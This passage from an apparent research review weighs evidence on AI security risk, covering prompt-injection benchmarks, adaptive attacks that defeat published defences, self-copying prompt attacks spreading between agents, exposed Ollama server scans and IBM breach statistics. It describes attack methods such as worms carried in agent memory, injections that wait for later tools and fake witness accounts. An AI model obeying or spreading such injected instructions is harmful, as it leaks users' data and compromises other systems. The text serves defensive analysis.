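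Du and colleagues tested their system on four test suites, including AgentDojo and AgentDyn. On the hardest, DTap, it reduced the attack success rate from 38.7% to 16.5% without reducing completed work. On the other three, the rate with the system was at most 1.4%. DTap's attacks come from an AI agent that searches for weaknesses instead of using fixed templates, which may explain part of the difference. However, the researchers also used a newer model for DTap, and the suites have different tasks.

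### Why fixed tests flatter a control

Developers can adjust a defence until every attack in a known set fails, but the resulting score measures resistance only to those attacks. A real attacker comes later and can learn what the defence blocks, then look for something it misses.

*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injections, using attacks that adapted to each defence. Most of the defences had attack success rates near zero in their original evaluations, but the adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12.

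A small number of adaptive attackers can make a fixed test very misleading. Suppose half of all attacks on an unprotected assistant succeed, and a filter cuts this to 1% in a fixed test. The hospital would expect the filter to prevent 98% of its losses. But if 5% of real attempts come from attackers who adapt and succeed 90% of the time, the overall success rate is about 5.5%, more than five times the test result. If adaptive attackers make half of the attempts, the rate is 45.5%, and the filter is barely worth having. Sensitive data probably attracts more adaptive attackers, so the filter may be least effective for the data that most needs protection.

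Nasr and colleagues assumed that attackers had large computing resources because they wanted to know whether an attacker could break each defence, not how many resources that would take. The 90% figure is therefore not an estimate of everyday risk. But even attackers who don't adapt can try again, which is one reason to be wary of products that claim to stop 95% of attacks, a rate Willison calls a failing grade in web security.

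Models can also be trained on the attacks used to test them. Li and colleagues focused on slightly older models because developers had probably trained many newer ones on widely used attack templates. A low attack success rate for a newer model may therefore be weak evidence that it can resist unfamiliar attacks. Debenedetti and colleagues had already warned against judging a defence by AgentDojo's default attacks alone.

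Controls that limit an agent's actions may hold up better, because an attacker has to reach the goal through actions that the rules permit. Narisetty and colleagues tested one such control, Progent, with a small open model in three of AgentDojo's environments. Under the standard attack, Progent reduced the attack success rate from 25.8% to 4.2%, but the share of tasks completed also fell, from 45% to 27%. An attack adapted to Progent succeeded 2.6% of the time. These results are encouraging but limited, because the researchers, whose company builds agent-security tools, tried only one kind of adaptive attack and acknowledge that it may have been weak. No attack succeeded in the office environment even without Progent, so the reduction in successful attacks came entirely from the other two environments.

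### The case against paying for resistance

In *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks*, a 2025 conference paper, Raff, Benaroch and Farris argue that most organisations don't need attack-resistant models. They write mainly about classifiers, such as spam filters and face recognition, rather than agents. A resistant classifier costs more to train and usually makes more mistakes on ordinary inputs, and these may do more damage than the attacks it stops.

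Their argument uses a simple break-even calculation. Let A be the ordinary model's accuracy, z the accuracy lost by making it resistant, p the share of inputs that are attacks, and k the cost of a successful attack divided by the cost of an ordinary mistake. The calculation assumes that every attack succeeds against the ordinary model, while attacks on the resistant one succeed only as often as it makes mistakes. Ignoring the cost of training, the resistant model is worth having if

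z < kpA / (1 − p + kp)

Suppose the ordinary model is 95% accurate, 1% of inputs are attacks, and a successful attack costs the same as an ordinary mistake. The resistant model is then worthwhile only if it loses no more than 0.95 percentage points of accuracy. If an attack costs 100 times as much as a mistake, the limit rises to about 48 points, but it falls below 0.1 points at that higher cost if only one input in 100,000 is an attack. The argument is therefore strong when attacks are rare and their costs are modest, but weak when a single successful attack is very expensive. Raff and colleagues accept that costs can differ by orders of magnitude, and they make exceptions for governments, banks and companies that supply models to others.

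Raff and colleagues also argue that ordinary design choices can remove much of the risk. Criminals once used stolen photographs and deepfakes to get past face recognition at a Chinese government tax office and obtained $77 million through false invoices. The researchers suggest that the office should have registered people in person and given them cryptographic keys. But they found no similar design fix for Cylance, an antivirus product that anyone could study at home. Its users could discover which pieces of text made a malicious file look harmless, and a more resistant model was one of the few remedies.

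Raff and colleagues say that hospitals do not yet seem to suffer attacks on their machine learning, because criminals find ransomware easier and more profitable. Their claim that attacks are unlikely is less convincing for AI agents, because a prompt injection can be a few sentences of ordinary language and a hospital's assistant may be able to reach the records that criminals want. The paper also dismisses data poisoning, partly because an attacker might have to change a lot of data, but the experiment by Souly and colleagues undermines that assumption.

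The advice about design applies much better to agents. The Rule of Two is such a design choice because it limits what an attacker can achieve, though it doesn't make the model more resistant. It works well for tasks that don't need all three properties. A resistant model is still valuable when the user needs tools that an attacker could also use, or when outside text has to determine an action.

### What the test suites leave out

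AgentDojo uses invented data, and its attack success rate counts every success equally, whether the agent posts a phishing link or empties a bank account. The suite can therefore help estimate the success rate in the loss formula, but not the loss per success.

Test suites also can't show whether an assistant with access to patient records attracts more attacks than one with access to recipes, because researchers decide how often to attack. In AgentDojo, attacks rarely succeeded when the goal was unusually sensitive, such as emailing an authentication code. Sensitive data may therefore attract more attempts and increase the loss from each success while making each attempt less likely to work, but one suite is weak evidence for a general pattern.

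Some test conditions exaggerate the danger and others understate it. AgentDojo places one injection in the main text of an innocent person's website, which a stranger normally couldn't edit. AgentDyn puts its web injections in advertising banners, where an attacker could buy space. However, AgentDojo doesn't cover assistants that handle several tasks without clearing their context. An attacker could inject an instruction to wait until a later task gives the assistant the tools needed for the attack, so the tool filter probably looks safer in the test than it would in such an assistant.

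## Experiments on spread between connected AI systems

AgentDojo and similar test suites test attacks on one agent at a time, so they can't show whether a compromised agent will compromise others. To study this, researchers plant an attack in one of several connected agents and track whether it spreads. In several experiments the attack reached most of the agents, but modest controls, such as a warning or an isolated workspace, sometimes stopped it completely. There is still little evidence about spread. *Connecting the Dots in Agentic AI Security* (Baek, Abuadbba and colleagues, 2026) examined 22 experimental studies of attacks on agents and found that most of the evidence came from single agents.

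### The first self-copying attacks

In 2024, Stav Cohen, Ron Bitton and Ben Nassi demonstrated Morris II, a prompt that copied itself between AI email assistants. Each assistant stored incoming mail and retrieved relevant messages when it drafted a new one. If it retrieved an infected message, the draft could carry a copy of the prompt to the next recipient. *AgentWorm* (Zhang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) notes that this attack never gained lasting control of an assistant and ended once the assistant stopped retrieving the infected message.

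*Agent Smith*, a 2024 simulation by Gu, Zheng and colleagues cited in *Network topology shapes consensus and vulnerability in LLM populations* (2026), involved agents that process images as well as text. According to its title, a single image can jailbreak a million of them "exponentially fast". If every compromised agent passes the image to one clean agent per round, the number of compromised agents doubles each round and, starting from one, exceeds a million after 20 rounds. The real number of rounds would be higher, because compromised agents increasingly meet one another.

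*Mind Viruses* (Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues, 2026) explains that in attacks of this kind, the agents' memory stored incoming text and images unchanged. The software therefore copied the attack, and the attacker did not have to persuade the model to pass it on. Many later experiments are harder for the attacker because the agent itself has to keep the attack and repeat it.

### Networks of agents in 2026

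Microsoft Research's *Red-teaming a network of agents* (2026) describes an attack on an internal platform where more than 100 agents acted for different people and became active every few minutes. Researchers sent one message to one agent. Each agent that received the message disclosed private data and forwarded it to another agent it chose.

Zhang and colleagues attacked OpenClaw, open-source software for running personal agents, which had more than 40,000 active installations. They ran 2,250 trials with five models. Papadopoulos and colleagues used a team of six coding agents and a chain of meetings in which two agents exchanged messages and then kept only their files.

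*Share-Borne AI Virus* (2026) studied assistants that had no direct contact with each other. Each worked for a different person and had a private memory, so the attack could spread only through documents the users shared. An infected assistant stored the attack in its memory and added it to documents it wrote later. The largest runs had 30 assistants and began with three infected documents.

| Experiment | Connections | Share affected | Speed or distance | What stopped or limited the spread |
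|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft Research | Direct messages among six agents | All six | Circulated for over 12 minutes | Limits on the agents' actions |
| Zhang and colleagues | Shared chat channels | 63% of trials succeeded | Up to five agents in succession | Copying errors; isolation blocked it completely |
| Papadopoulos and colleagues | Chain of two-agent meetings | About half of meetings | Nearly constant success after the second meeting | A warning in the agents' instructions |
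| *Share-Borne AI Virus* | Documents shared among 30 assistants | 60% to 100% of assistants | About one new assistant every two time steps | Too few clean assistants left |

On Microsoft's platform, each compromised agent passed the message to one other agent, so R, the average number of new victims per compromised agent, was about 1. The attack could circulate but not multiply. It still caused more than 100 model calls, which the victims' owners paid for.

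Infections in the document experiment grew steadily rather than exponentially, because the attack spread only when people shared files. It eventually reached 60% to 80% of assistants running GPT-5.6 Luna, compared with 90% to 100% of those running GPT-OSS-120B or DeepSeek-V4-Pro.

### Estimating R

*Share-Borne AI Virus* gives enough detail to estimate R. The researchers traced each infection to the last infected source the assistant had read beforehand. Across the 12 large runs, 103 assistants became infected in the first 15 time steps, and they infected about 171 others. That gives an R of 1.66. By model, R ranged from 1.32 for GPT-5.6 Luna to 2.12 for Kimi-K2.6.

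The overall R was 1.66, so a control would have to prevent more than about 40% of transmissions (1 − 1/1.66) to bring it below 1. This estimate is rough because a single assistant running Kimi-K2.6 infected 19 others. Without that assistant, the overall R would be about 1.5 and the required reduction about 33%. R fell below 1 later in every model's runs, but mainly because few clean assistants remained, so the decline is not a sign of successful defence.

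Fast containment might reduce R by the required amount. The median time between an assistant's infection and the infections it caused was ten steps. If staff isolated each infected assistant and withdrew its documents within ten steps, they would prevent roughly half of its transmissions and reduce R to about 0.83.

Defenders could also focus on protecting the most widely read assistants. The 20% of infected assistants that spread the attack most caused 69% of transmissions, while 53% infected nobody. Preventing that 69% would, in theory, reduce R to about 0.5. The true benefit would be smaller, because some of the protected assistants would be infected from another source, and nobody can identify every major spreader in advance. The approach would also help less with GPT-5.6 Luna, since none of its assistants infected more than three others.

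In *Mind Viruses*, infected agents passed the attack on in about half of their meetings. This is not a measurement of R, but it implies that R exceeds 1 if each infected agent meets more than two clean agents before someone removes the infection.

### Contacts and network layout

The number of contacts with infected documents limited the document attack more than the assistants' resistance did. Assistants that read an infected document adopted the attack in 69% to 100% of cases, depending on the model. But only 18% to 55% of the documents that clean assistants read were infected.

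How agents are connected also affects how far an attack spreads. Papadopoulos and colleagues found that far fewer coding agents adopted the attack when the first infected agent could message only one teammate, who then had to pass it to the rest. This comparison probably exaggerates the effect, because the researchers had developed their attacks in teams where the first agent could message everyone.

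*From Spark to Fire* (2026) separates the effect of network layout from that of persuasion by using a meaningless codeword that agents have little reason to refuse. Five agents communicated for five rounds in a star, a one-way chain or a fully connected network, with 20 trials of each. A codeword that starts at one end of the chain needs at least four rounds to reach the other end, but in the fully connected network it can reach every agent in one round. A chain therefore gives defenders more time, and they can stop the spread by cutting a single link.

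Network layout was a much weaker predictor of spread in the smaller networks of *Share-Borne AI Virus*, which had three to 12 assistants. Measures such as the number of connections had almost no correlation with the share of assistants infected. Every assistant in these networks was reachable from the starting point, so the results don't show what would happen if an organisation removed connections altogether.

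### Memory, trust and permissions

An attack spreads more often if the agent's software reloads it automatically. Some agents in *Mind Viruses* saved the attack in a file that became part of their instructions at the start of every session, and they infected the next agent in 55% of meetings. Agents that saved it in an ordinary file infected the next agent in only 17%, mostly because they never tried to pass it on.

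Shared documents can also reinfect an assistant after someone has cleared its memory. In one run in *Share-Borne AI Virus*, a single document kept infecting new readers for 41 time steps and caused 22 of the 30 infections, either directly or through later transmissions. Defenders therefore have to find the infected documents as well as the infected assistants.

Agents that distrust messages from strangers are harder to infect. Infections fell substantially when Papadopoulos and colleagues told their agents that they were communicating on a social network. A paragraph warning agents about self-spreading ideas gave almost complete protection, even against attacks designed to overcome it. Some warned agents also persuaded infected ones to delete the attack. However, the researchers used a fairly simple method to develop their attacks, so a more skilled attacker might succeed.

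Checking a claim with other agents is less reliable. In another test on Microsoft's platform, three fake accounts contacted an agent about an invented audit and named one another as witnesses. Many agents that tried to verify the story this way then disclosed sensitive information. Agreement between accounts is weak evidence when an attacker can create any number of them.

Permissions can stop an attack even when it fools the model. OpenClaw's built-in isolation, which restricts what an agent can change, completely blocked the attack by Zhang and colleagues, but none of the public configurations they examined had the effective controls switched on. The main attack in *Share-Borne AI Virus* needed permission to send documents to the attacker's server, which repaired damaged copies of the attack. A version without the server, tested on a different model, infected only 21% of assistants. After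 the first transmission, infected assistants left the attack out of about 65% of the documents they wrote.

Another option is to screen what an assistant saves to memory. A classifier tested in the same study flagged every infected memory from the main attack, but it also flagged four of 24 harmless memories that contained instructions. The attacker did not adapt to the classifier, so the classifier could perform much worse in practice.

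A control that blocks half of all transmissions can't reliably protect a single assistant, but it could still end an outbreak with an R of 1.66. This works only if the control has an independent chance of catching each copy. A filter that recognises half of all attack texts might miss a particular text every time, in which case it wouldn't slow the spread of identical copies of that text.

### Failure without contact

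Many systems can also fail at the same time without infecting one another. Suppose 1,000 hospitals buy assistants that come from different vendors but run on the same model, and the assistants can't communicate with one another. An attacker emails the same hidden instruction to every hospital. No assistant passes it on, so R is zero. The attack may still compromise hundreds of them, because an attack that has worked once on a model often works again.

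This is a common-cause failure, because the same model processes the attacker's text in every product. Each vendor adds its own instructions, tools and filters, which may protect some of the products. *SoK* identifies other shared components that could also make products fail together, including software libraries, document collections and suppliers' update channels.

The two kinds of failure need different responses. Disconnecting infected agents can stop an attack from spreading, but it doesn't help hospitals that received the malicious email directly. Repairing the shared model could protect all of them at once.

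Using several models helps only if they have different weaknesses, and often they don't. Kim and colleagues found that the models they compared shared many ordinary mistakes. In the competition described by Dziemian and colleagues, attacks that had beaten the most resistant model often worked on the others.

A shared developer is a poor predictor of whether two models will be vulnerable to the same attacks. The attacks that Papadopoulos and colleagues developed against Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 usually worked on Google's Gemini 3 Flash but never on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6. Different models may also share a weakness outside the model. When Zhang and colleagues spread their attack through add-on software from a public marketplace, 82% of attempts succeeded, and the attack got past the safety reasoning of all five models tested.

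A shared model can also make contagion worse. *Share-Borne AI Virus* used the same model for every assistant within a run and tuned the attack to that model. When an attack works on only one model and assistants share documents at random, an outbreak with a starting R of 1.66 would die out if fewer than 60% of assistants used that model. That threshold is lower if the attack also partly works on the other models.

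### Spread between organisations

*SoK* extends these concerns to critical infrastructure with a hypothetical example. An electricity company's assistant retrieves a document that an attacker has altered and recommends an unsafe but plausible change to the grid. An operator under time pressure accepts the advice. The change strains neighbouring systems, while other software reuses the same false information and delays the repair.

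Researchers have observed parts of this sequence separately, but the complete sequence is an inference.

| Step | Evidence |
|---|---|
| An altered document misleads an assistant | Observed in many prompt injection experiments |
| A hurried operator accepts bad advice | Inferred for control rooms; red teams have exploited tired reviewers in other settings |
| Other AI systems reuse the false information | Observed among simulated assistants that share documents |
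| A local failure spreads to connected infrastructure | Well established for failures that don't involve AI |
| One altered document causes failures in several infrastructure systems | Inferred |

The review also suggests that AI systems meant to protect infrastructure could worsen a disturbance by reacting to one another's actions. It acknowledges that evidence on spread between systems is sparse, with only 23 sources found on the subject, compared with 157 on new capabilities for attack and defence. These counts don't measure how often such failures occur.

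*SoK* argues that AI could spread failures at the speed of software, whereas physical failures may take hours to spread, giving operators time to respond. The experiments support this only for some kinds of connection. Microsoft's agents could forward a message within minutes, but the document attack could spread only as fast as people shared files. A hospital therefore has less time to react if its agents can contact a supplier's agents directly than if its staff exchange documents with the supplier.

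Containment is also harder when several organisations are involved. Reid and colleagues distinguish systems that one organisation controls, shared systems with agreed rules, and open environments with no central authority. A hospital can disconnect its own agents but can't disconnect a supplier's or delete infected documents from the supplier's files, so it needs an agreement about who will do so and how quickly.

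### How realistic the experiments are

Several features of these experiments made spread easier than it would usually be in practice. The networks in *Share-Borne AI Virus* had identical models and no staff looking for attacks. The agents in the *Mind Viruses* meetings often had no other work and could talk for ten or more turns. Giving them coding tasks reduced the spread, mainly because infected agents turned to the tasks and failed to pass the attack on.

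Developing the attacks also took repeated testing against particular models. *Share-Borne AI Virus* reports that it took 4,002 trial runs to develop an attack that spread reliably on GPT-5.6 Luna, compared with 109 for GPT-OSS-120B. But the model calls for Luna cost only about $199, which would not deter a serious attacker. Attacks with harmful aims spread less well than the mixture in the main experiment, which included many harmless preferences. The share of Luna assistants infected fell from 38% to 27%.

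Microsoft reports that Claude Sonnet 4.5 was nearly immune to prompt injection in a simulated marketplace, while GPT-5 did poorly in the network tests. Because these results concern different models, they don't show that networks make a model more vulnerable. A fair test would attack the same model alone and in a network.

Evidence from public networks is more reassuring. Papadopoulos and colleagues built a copy of Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, and could not develop a message that spread through its posts by persuasion alone. They had moderate success only after adding conventional malicious software. They also searched the real Moltbook and found several attempts at self-spreading messages, but no sign that any had been very successful. They argue that attackers often have easier options, such as flooding the site with automated posts. Self-copying is more useful for reaching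 an internal company agent that outsiders can't contact directly.

Other features of the experiments probably understate the danger. Real networks can be far larger than 30 agents and operate for years, which gives attackers more targets and more time. In the smaller networks of *Share-Borne AI Virus*, 65 of 69 chains of infection involving DeepSeek-V4-Pro were still active, or had infected every agent, when the run ended. The generous permissions assumed in the experiments also occur in practice, since OpenClaw by default allows agents to save unscreened memories and contact public websites.

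The researchers also had complete records of who had read which document, which they needed to trace the infections and estimate R. A real organisation usually sees only its own agents. On Microsoft's platform, agents could pass on information without detecting their role in an attack, which made its source hard to trace from any one agent's records.

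## Scans, breach statistics and surveys of organisations

Exposed AI servers and missing access controls are common, but little reliable evidence shows how much they add to the risk of an attack. Internet scans count the servers that a stranger could reach, but seldom show whether an attacker has used them. Studies of data breaches mostly cover organisations that have been breached, so they can't show whether better-protected organisations have fewer breaches.

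### Counting exposed servers

Many scans look for Ollama, a free program that runs language models on the user's own computer. By default, Ollama accepts requests only from the computer it runs on. But the official version for Docker, a popular system for packaging software, accepts them from any network, and tutorials often tell users to change the default setting. Ollama has no built-in login, so unless a firewall blocks access, anyone who finds such a server can use its models, delete them or add new ones.

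Xu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Ollama in the Wild*, scanned every IPv4 address (the older type of internet address) daily for a year from February 2025. In *Silent Brothers*, SentinelLABS, a security company's research team, describes 293 days of scanning with Censys, which maps the internet. Hou, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling the Landscape of LLM Deployment in the Wild*, used a search engine for internet-connected systems to count deployments of 15 kinds of AI software. For Censys's *Ollama Drama*, researchers also sent two test questions to each server they found.

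| Source | Headline count | Closer look |
|---|---|---|
| Xu and colleagues | 152,137 addresses in a year | 16,059 responded on the last day |
| SentinelLABS | 175,108 servers in 293 days | 36% appeared only once |
| Hou and colleagues | 320,102 services in April 2025 | 155,423 ran Ollama; some of the rest were general programming tools |
| Censys | 10,600 Ollama servers | About 1,500 answered a test question |

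The totals for long periods are far larger than the number of servers online at any one time, and they may count some servers repeatedly because home connections and cloud servers often change address. The daily count is a better guide to the trend, and it rose by 53% over the year that Xu and colleagues studied.

Search engines can inflate the numbers too. Hou and colleagues used one to count 155,423 Ollama services on 20 April 2025, but direct scans by Xu and colleagues found at most 16,821 in a day, on 25 April. The search engine may have listed servers that had already gone offline, or listed the same server several times. The direct scans would have missed servers on non-standard ports, but Censys found that these made up only a little more than a quarter of Ollama servers, far too few to explain a ninefold difference.

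A scan can also show that a server is exposed, meaning that it answers strangers, but usually not whether an attacker has compromised it or what data it holds. Only 14% of the servers in the Censys study answered a test question, although some of the others may have been open but without a model ready to run. Xu and colleagues note that security companies have recorded attempts to exploit such servers. To estimate how likely a compromise is, researchers would also need to know what share of exposed servers attackers break into each year.

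SentinelLABS found that more than 48% of servers advertised support for tool calling, which lets a model request actions from other software. It considers exposed servers with tools the most serious risk in its data. But advertised support doesn't show how many servers had tools connected, or whether those tools could reach anything valuable.

The scans provide evidence about shared faults. About 48% of the servers used the same compressed model format, so a single flaw in how software handles that format could make many of them fail together. Applying this share to SentinelLABS's full count gives about 84,000 servers that could be vulnerable. Applying it to the 16,059 servers that Xu and colleagues found online on one day gives about 7,700, which is a better estimate of how many an attacker could reach at once.

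Old flaws also persist. Xu and colleagues found that only 0.43% to 2.90% of addresses running versions of Ollama with any of five known flaws later upgraded to a fixed version. This probably understates how often owners install updates, because half of all addresses appeared on five days or fewer. Most of the improvement came from old addresses disappearing and new ones appearing with newer software.

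### IBM's breach studies

IBM sponsors an annual study of the cost of data breaches that began in 2005. The Ponemon Institute, a research firm, conducts the interviews, and IBM analyses and publishes the results. IBM (2026) reports an average cost of $4.99 million across 602 organisations that had breaches between March 2025 and February 2026. ComplexDiscovery's *Policy without control* points out that IBM sells the kinds of security products that the findings favour.

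For IBM's *Cost of a Data Breach Report 2025* (2025), interviewees estimate what their organisation spent on detecting the breach, notifying people and responding, and how much business it lost. The study excludes very small and very large breaches, and the largest it included involved 113,620 records. The average cost therefore leaves out the rare, enormous losses that can make up most of the total, and the study can't show how costs grow when a system holds data on millions of people.

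The 2025 edition offers some evidence on data sensitivity. Breaches of customer data that identified people cost $160 per record, compared with $115 for anonymised customer data. Healthcare was the industry with the most expensive breaches, at $7.42 million on average, but only 2% of the sample, or about 12 organisations, worked in healthcare. With so few, one unusually expensive breach could change the average considerably. Healthcare organisations also differ from others in ways besides data sensitivity, such as how long their breaches took to identify and contain (279 days, compared with 241 overall).

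Weak controls were common in the 2026 sample. ComplexDiscovery reports that 53% of organisations had not encrypted their sensitive data both in storage and in transit. According to *Ten Takeaways from IBM's 2026 Cost of a Data Breach Report*, a summary by the law firm Baker Donelson, only 46% secured the credentials that software uses in AI workflows. Of those that did, 39% used a system for managing passwords and keys, which is about 18% of the whole sample. These figures don't show how many credentials had leaked.

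### Factors that go with higher or lower costs

Each year IBM compares the average cost of a breach with the cost in organisations that have a particular feature. The table shows the 2026 study's four largest differences in each direction.

| Factor | Difference from average cost |
|---|---|
| Supply-chain breach | +$227,250 |
| Complex security systems | +$208,265 |
| Software that the organisation can't see or locate (shadow IT) | +$201,165 |
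| Noncompliance with regulations | +$201,112 |
| Encryption | −$213,478 |
| Managing encryption keys throughout their use | −$214,923 |
| Identity and access management | −$225,622 |
| Security built into software development | −$253,805 |

IBM examines each of its 30 factors in isolation, so an organisation can't add up their effects. The 2025 study included 21 factors associated with lower costs, and their reductions total about $3.8 million. If the effects were separate, an organisation with all 21 would cut the cost of an average breach from $4.44 million to less than $0.7 million. More likely, the same well-run organisations have many of these features, so the reduction measured for each factor includes some of the effect of the others.

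One of the 21 was the use of quantum security tools, which was associated with a saving of $196,951. This is hard to explain as a direct effect, because none of the attack methods in the study involved a quantum computer. Organisations that buy such tools probably have larger security budgets and more experienced staff. The same could be true of organisations that manage access carefully, though there are much better reasons to think access controls themselves help.

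### The 97% figure

In the 2025 study, 13% of the organisations reported a breach of an AI model or application, and 97% of those lacked proper AI access controls. All the organisations studied had already had some kind of data breach, so the 13% can't be applied to organisations in general. It amounts to about 78 organisations, of which only about two had proper controls. Even in a random sample of that size, the true share without controls could plausibly be as low as 91%, and IBM warns that its sample wasn't random.

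The 97% sounds like strong evidence that missing controls cause breaches, but it means little without the share among organisations whose AI systems weren't breached. The usual way to compare the two groups is an odds ratio. If a share *a* of breached organisations lacked controls, and a share *b* of unbreached ones did, then

odds ratio = [a / (1 − a)] / [b / (1 − b)]

If 97% of unbreached organisations lacked controls, the same share as among breached ones, the ratio is 1 and there is no association. If 90% did, the ratio is (0.97/0.03) / (0.90/0.10), or about 3.6, which would be a strong association. If 99% did, the ratio is about 0.3, and organisations with controls would appear more likely to have a breach.

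In the 2026 study, the share of organisations with an AI breach rose to 21%, and 92% of those organisations lacked access controls such as multifactor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity besides a password. ComplexDiscovery reports that only 40% of the full sample applied access controls to AI models and data. If both figures refer to the same controls, about 51% of the organisations without an AI breach also lacked them, which gives a rough odds ratio of 11 between lacking the controls and having an AI breach.

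However, the two figures may refer to different standards, since an organisation could apply some access controls without having "proper" ones. If only 20% of the full sample had controls that met the stricter standard, the ratio would be about 3.5, and if 10% did, it would be 1.4. Wording can matter a lot in these studies. In the 2025 report, 63% of organisations lacked policies to manage AI or detect shadow AI, but 87% said they had no policies or processes to mitigate AI risk.

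Other biases could raise or lower the ratio. People whose AI system has just been breached may be quicker to say that its controls were inadequate, which would raise the ratio. Organisations that hardly use AI may have no AI controls and no AI system to breach, which would lower it. Every organisation in the comparison group had another kind of breach, so the group's security may be worse than average. The 2026 figures are more informative than the 97%, but they don't show how much access controls reduce the risk.

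The average cost of these breaches also gives little sign that attacks on AI are unusually harmful. In 2025, a breach that targeted an organisation's AI cost $4.46 million on average, almost the same as the overall average of $4.44 million. The type of attack may affect the cost more than whether it targets AI. Help Net Security's *Data breach cost 2026 averaged $4.99 million, AI attacks ran higher* (2026) reports that attacks that extracted sensitive training data from a model cost $6.07 million. Compromised applications, plug-ins and connections between programs were among the most common causes, but these breaches cost only $4.37 million on average, according to ComplexDiscovery.

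### Shadow AI

In IBM's 2025 report, breaches cost an average of $4.74 million at organisations with a high level of shadow AI and $4.07 million at those with little or none, a difference of $670,000. Breaches that involved a shadow AI incident cost $4.63 million, about $200,000 more than the overall average. The second difference is smaller partly because the overall average includes the shadow AI breaches.

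In 2026, the share of organisations with a shadow AI incident rose from 20% to 43%, and the average cost of such breaches rose to $5.39 million. If 43% of the breaches in the overall average involved shadow AI, the rest must have cost about $4.69 million on average, or about $700,000 less. The same calculation for 2025 gives a difference of about $240,000. Shadow AI may have become more common and more harmful, but IBM recruits different organisations each year, and companies may have become better at detecting it.

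*From Frontier to Shadow AI* draws on interviews with 32 leaders at 27 Australian communications, energy and water organisations, held between December 2025 and April 2026. Only one organisation reported no shadow AI, and it credited its early blocking of unapproved tools. Some interviewees at other organisations estimated that 80% or 90% of staff used such tools. If nearly every organisation has some shadow AI, its presence alone can't explain why some have breaches and others don't. Researchers would have to measure how much staff use it and what data they share.

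Staff had uploaded engineering drawings, spreadsheets and regulatory submissions to public chatbots. One organisation's monitoring software raised more than 1,300 alerts in a month. Interviewees mostly described the incidents as minor, and one said their organisation had not seen enough risk to justify drastic enforcement. They reported no unapproved AI agents, so the chatbots could expose whatever staff shared with them but probably couldn't take harmful actions in the organisations' systems.

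The absence of serious incidents is weak evidence of safety. If each of the 27 organisations had an independent 5% chance of a serious incident in a given year, there would be a 25% chance that none of them had one. Leaders may also be unaware of some incidents, because monitoring seldom covers personal phones and computers. Several interviewees preferred monitoring to blocking because they feared a ban would move the activity to devices they couldn't monitor.

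### Incident records and software libraries

Public incident records show which failures get reported. *Standardized Threat Taxonomy for AI Security, Governance, and Regulatory Compliance* (Huwyler, 2025) sorts 133 cases from the AI Incident Database, a public collection of harms involving AI, into nine categories. The cases date from 30 May to 17 November 2025. Misuse accounted for 81 of them (61%), unreliable outputs for 36 (27%) and supply-chain problems for seven (5%).

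These figures are weak evidence of how often attackers target AI systems. The misuse category combines prompt injection and jailbreaks with deepfakes and disinformation, in which people use AI to harm others. Every case fitted one of the nine categories, possibly only because the categories are broad. The paper's method section also gives different dates, 2019 to 2025, and lists unreliable outputs and bias as the most common failures. More importantly for threat exacerbators, the published results don't include how many users each system had, what data it could access or which controls were missing.

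Software libraries are another source of shared weaknesses. In *Multi-Agent Framework for Threat Mitigation and Resilience in AI–Based Systems*, Foundjem, Tidjon and colleagues (2025) studied 854 machine-learning code repositories and traced known flaws to the components those repositories depend on. Vulnerabilities were most prominent in widely used projects such as TensorFlow (for building models) and OpenCV (for processing images). The components behind the most severe flaws included OpenSSL, which encrypts internet traffic, and the Linux kernel, the core of an operating system.

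Foundjem and colleagues also report that some clusters of vulnerable libraries lack effective ways to track problems and distribute fixes, which would give attackers more time. But a long list of known flaws could reflect close scrutiny as much as poor security, because popular libraries attract more security researchers. A flaw is harmless if attackers can't reach it. The text editor Vim, for example, was among the components with severe flaws, but an AI system may never run the copy of Vim installed alongside it.

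### Why the samples mislead

The sources cover different organisations and events, and in most of them the effect of a condition can be confused with the effect of size or popularity.

| Evidence | Sample | Who did or paid for it | What it misses | How size can mislead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Server scans | Servers that answer on the public internet | Universities and security companies | Most break-ins, and the data on each server | Large organisations run more servers but may have better firewalls |
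| IBM's studies | Organisations with a breach of moderate size | IBM, which sells security products | Unbreached organisations and undetected breaches | Large organisations may have both more shadow AI and higher costs |
| *From Frontier to Shadow AI* | Leaders at 27 Australian organisations | Australia's national science agency | Much of the use on personal devices | Leaders of large organisations may see less of what staff do |
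| Huwyler | 133 publicly reported incidents | A business school researcher | Incidents that organisations keep private | Well-known companies attract more reports |
| Foundjem and colleagues | Code repositories, incident records and research papers | University engineers | Undiscovered flaws | Popular libraries attract more scrutiny |

An organisation's size can even make a useful control look harmful. Suppose there are 1,000 large organisations, of which 800 have access controls, and 1,000 small ones, of which 200 do. Large organisations have a 20% chance of an AI breach with controls and a 40% chance without. For small ones, the chances are 2% and 4%. Controls halve the risk in both groups, but 164 of the 1,000 organisations with controls have a breach, compared with 112 of the 1,000 without. An analyst who ignored size would conclude that controls increase the risk by nearly half.

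To measure a condition's effect, researchers would have to ask breached and unbreached organisations the same questions, preferably before any breach. They would also need to record each organisation's size, AI use, data sensitivity and the number of attacks it faced. Insurers could supply some of this information, since they often ask about controls before selling a policy and later learn about claims.

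Such a study would have to be large. If 2% of organisations without a control have an AI breach each year, and the control halves that rate, researchers would need about 2,300 organisations with the control and as many without it to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference in a year. A study that compares breached organisations with similar unbreached ones would need fewer, but would have to rely on records or memories of which controls were in place. To learn whether two conditions multiply each other's effects, researchers would need enough organisations with both conditions, with each one alone and with neither.

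An experiment would control for size better. Xu and colleagues found that the five networks with the most exposed Ollama servers all belonged to cloud or hosting companies, and suggested that such companies notify their customers. A company could warn a randomly chosen half of the affected customers first and compare how many servers attackers took over in each half. Random selection would make customers in the two halves similar in size, data and skill, so a large difference in takeovers would probably be due to the warning.

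## Case reports of small flaws with large consequences

Breach statistics seldom show how an attack got from its first flaw to its final harm, but several recent case reports are detailed enough to suggest which conditions mattered. In three of the best-documented cases, the intruders used a forgotten password, stolen access tokens and a tampered software package, and never had to fool a language model. The damage depended mostly on what these gave access to. In a fourth case, EchoLeak, researchers fooled the model and could have reached very sensitive data, but there is no known theft.

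### The McHire password

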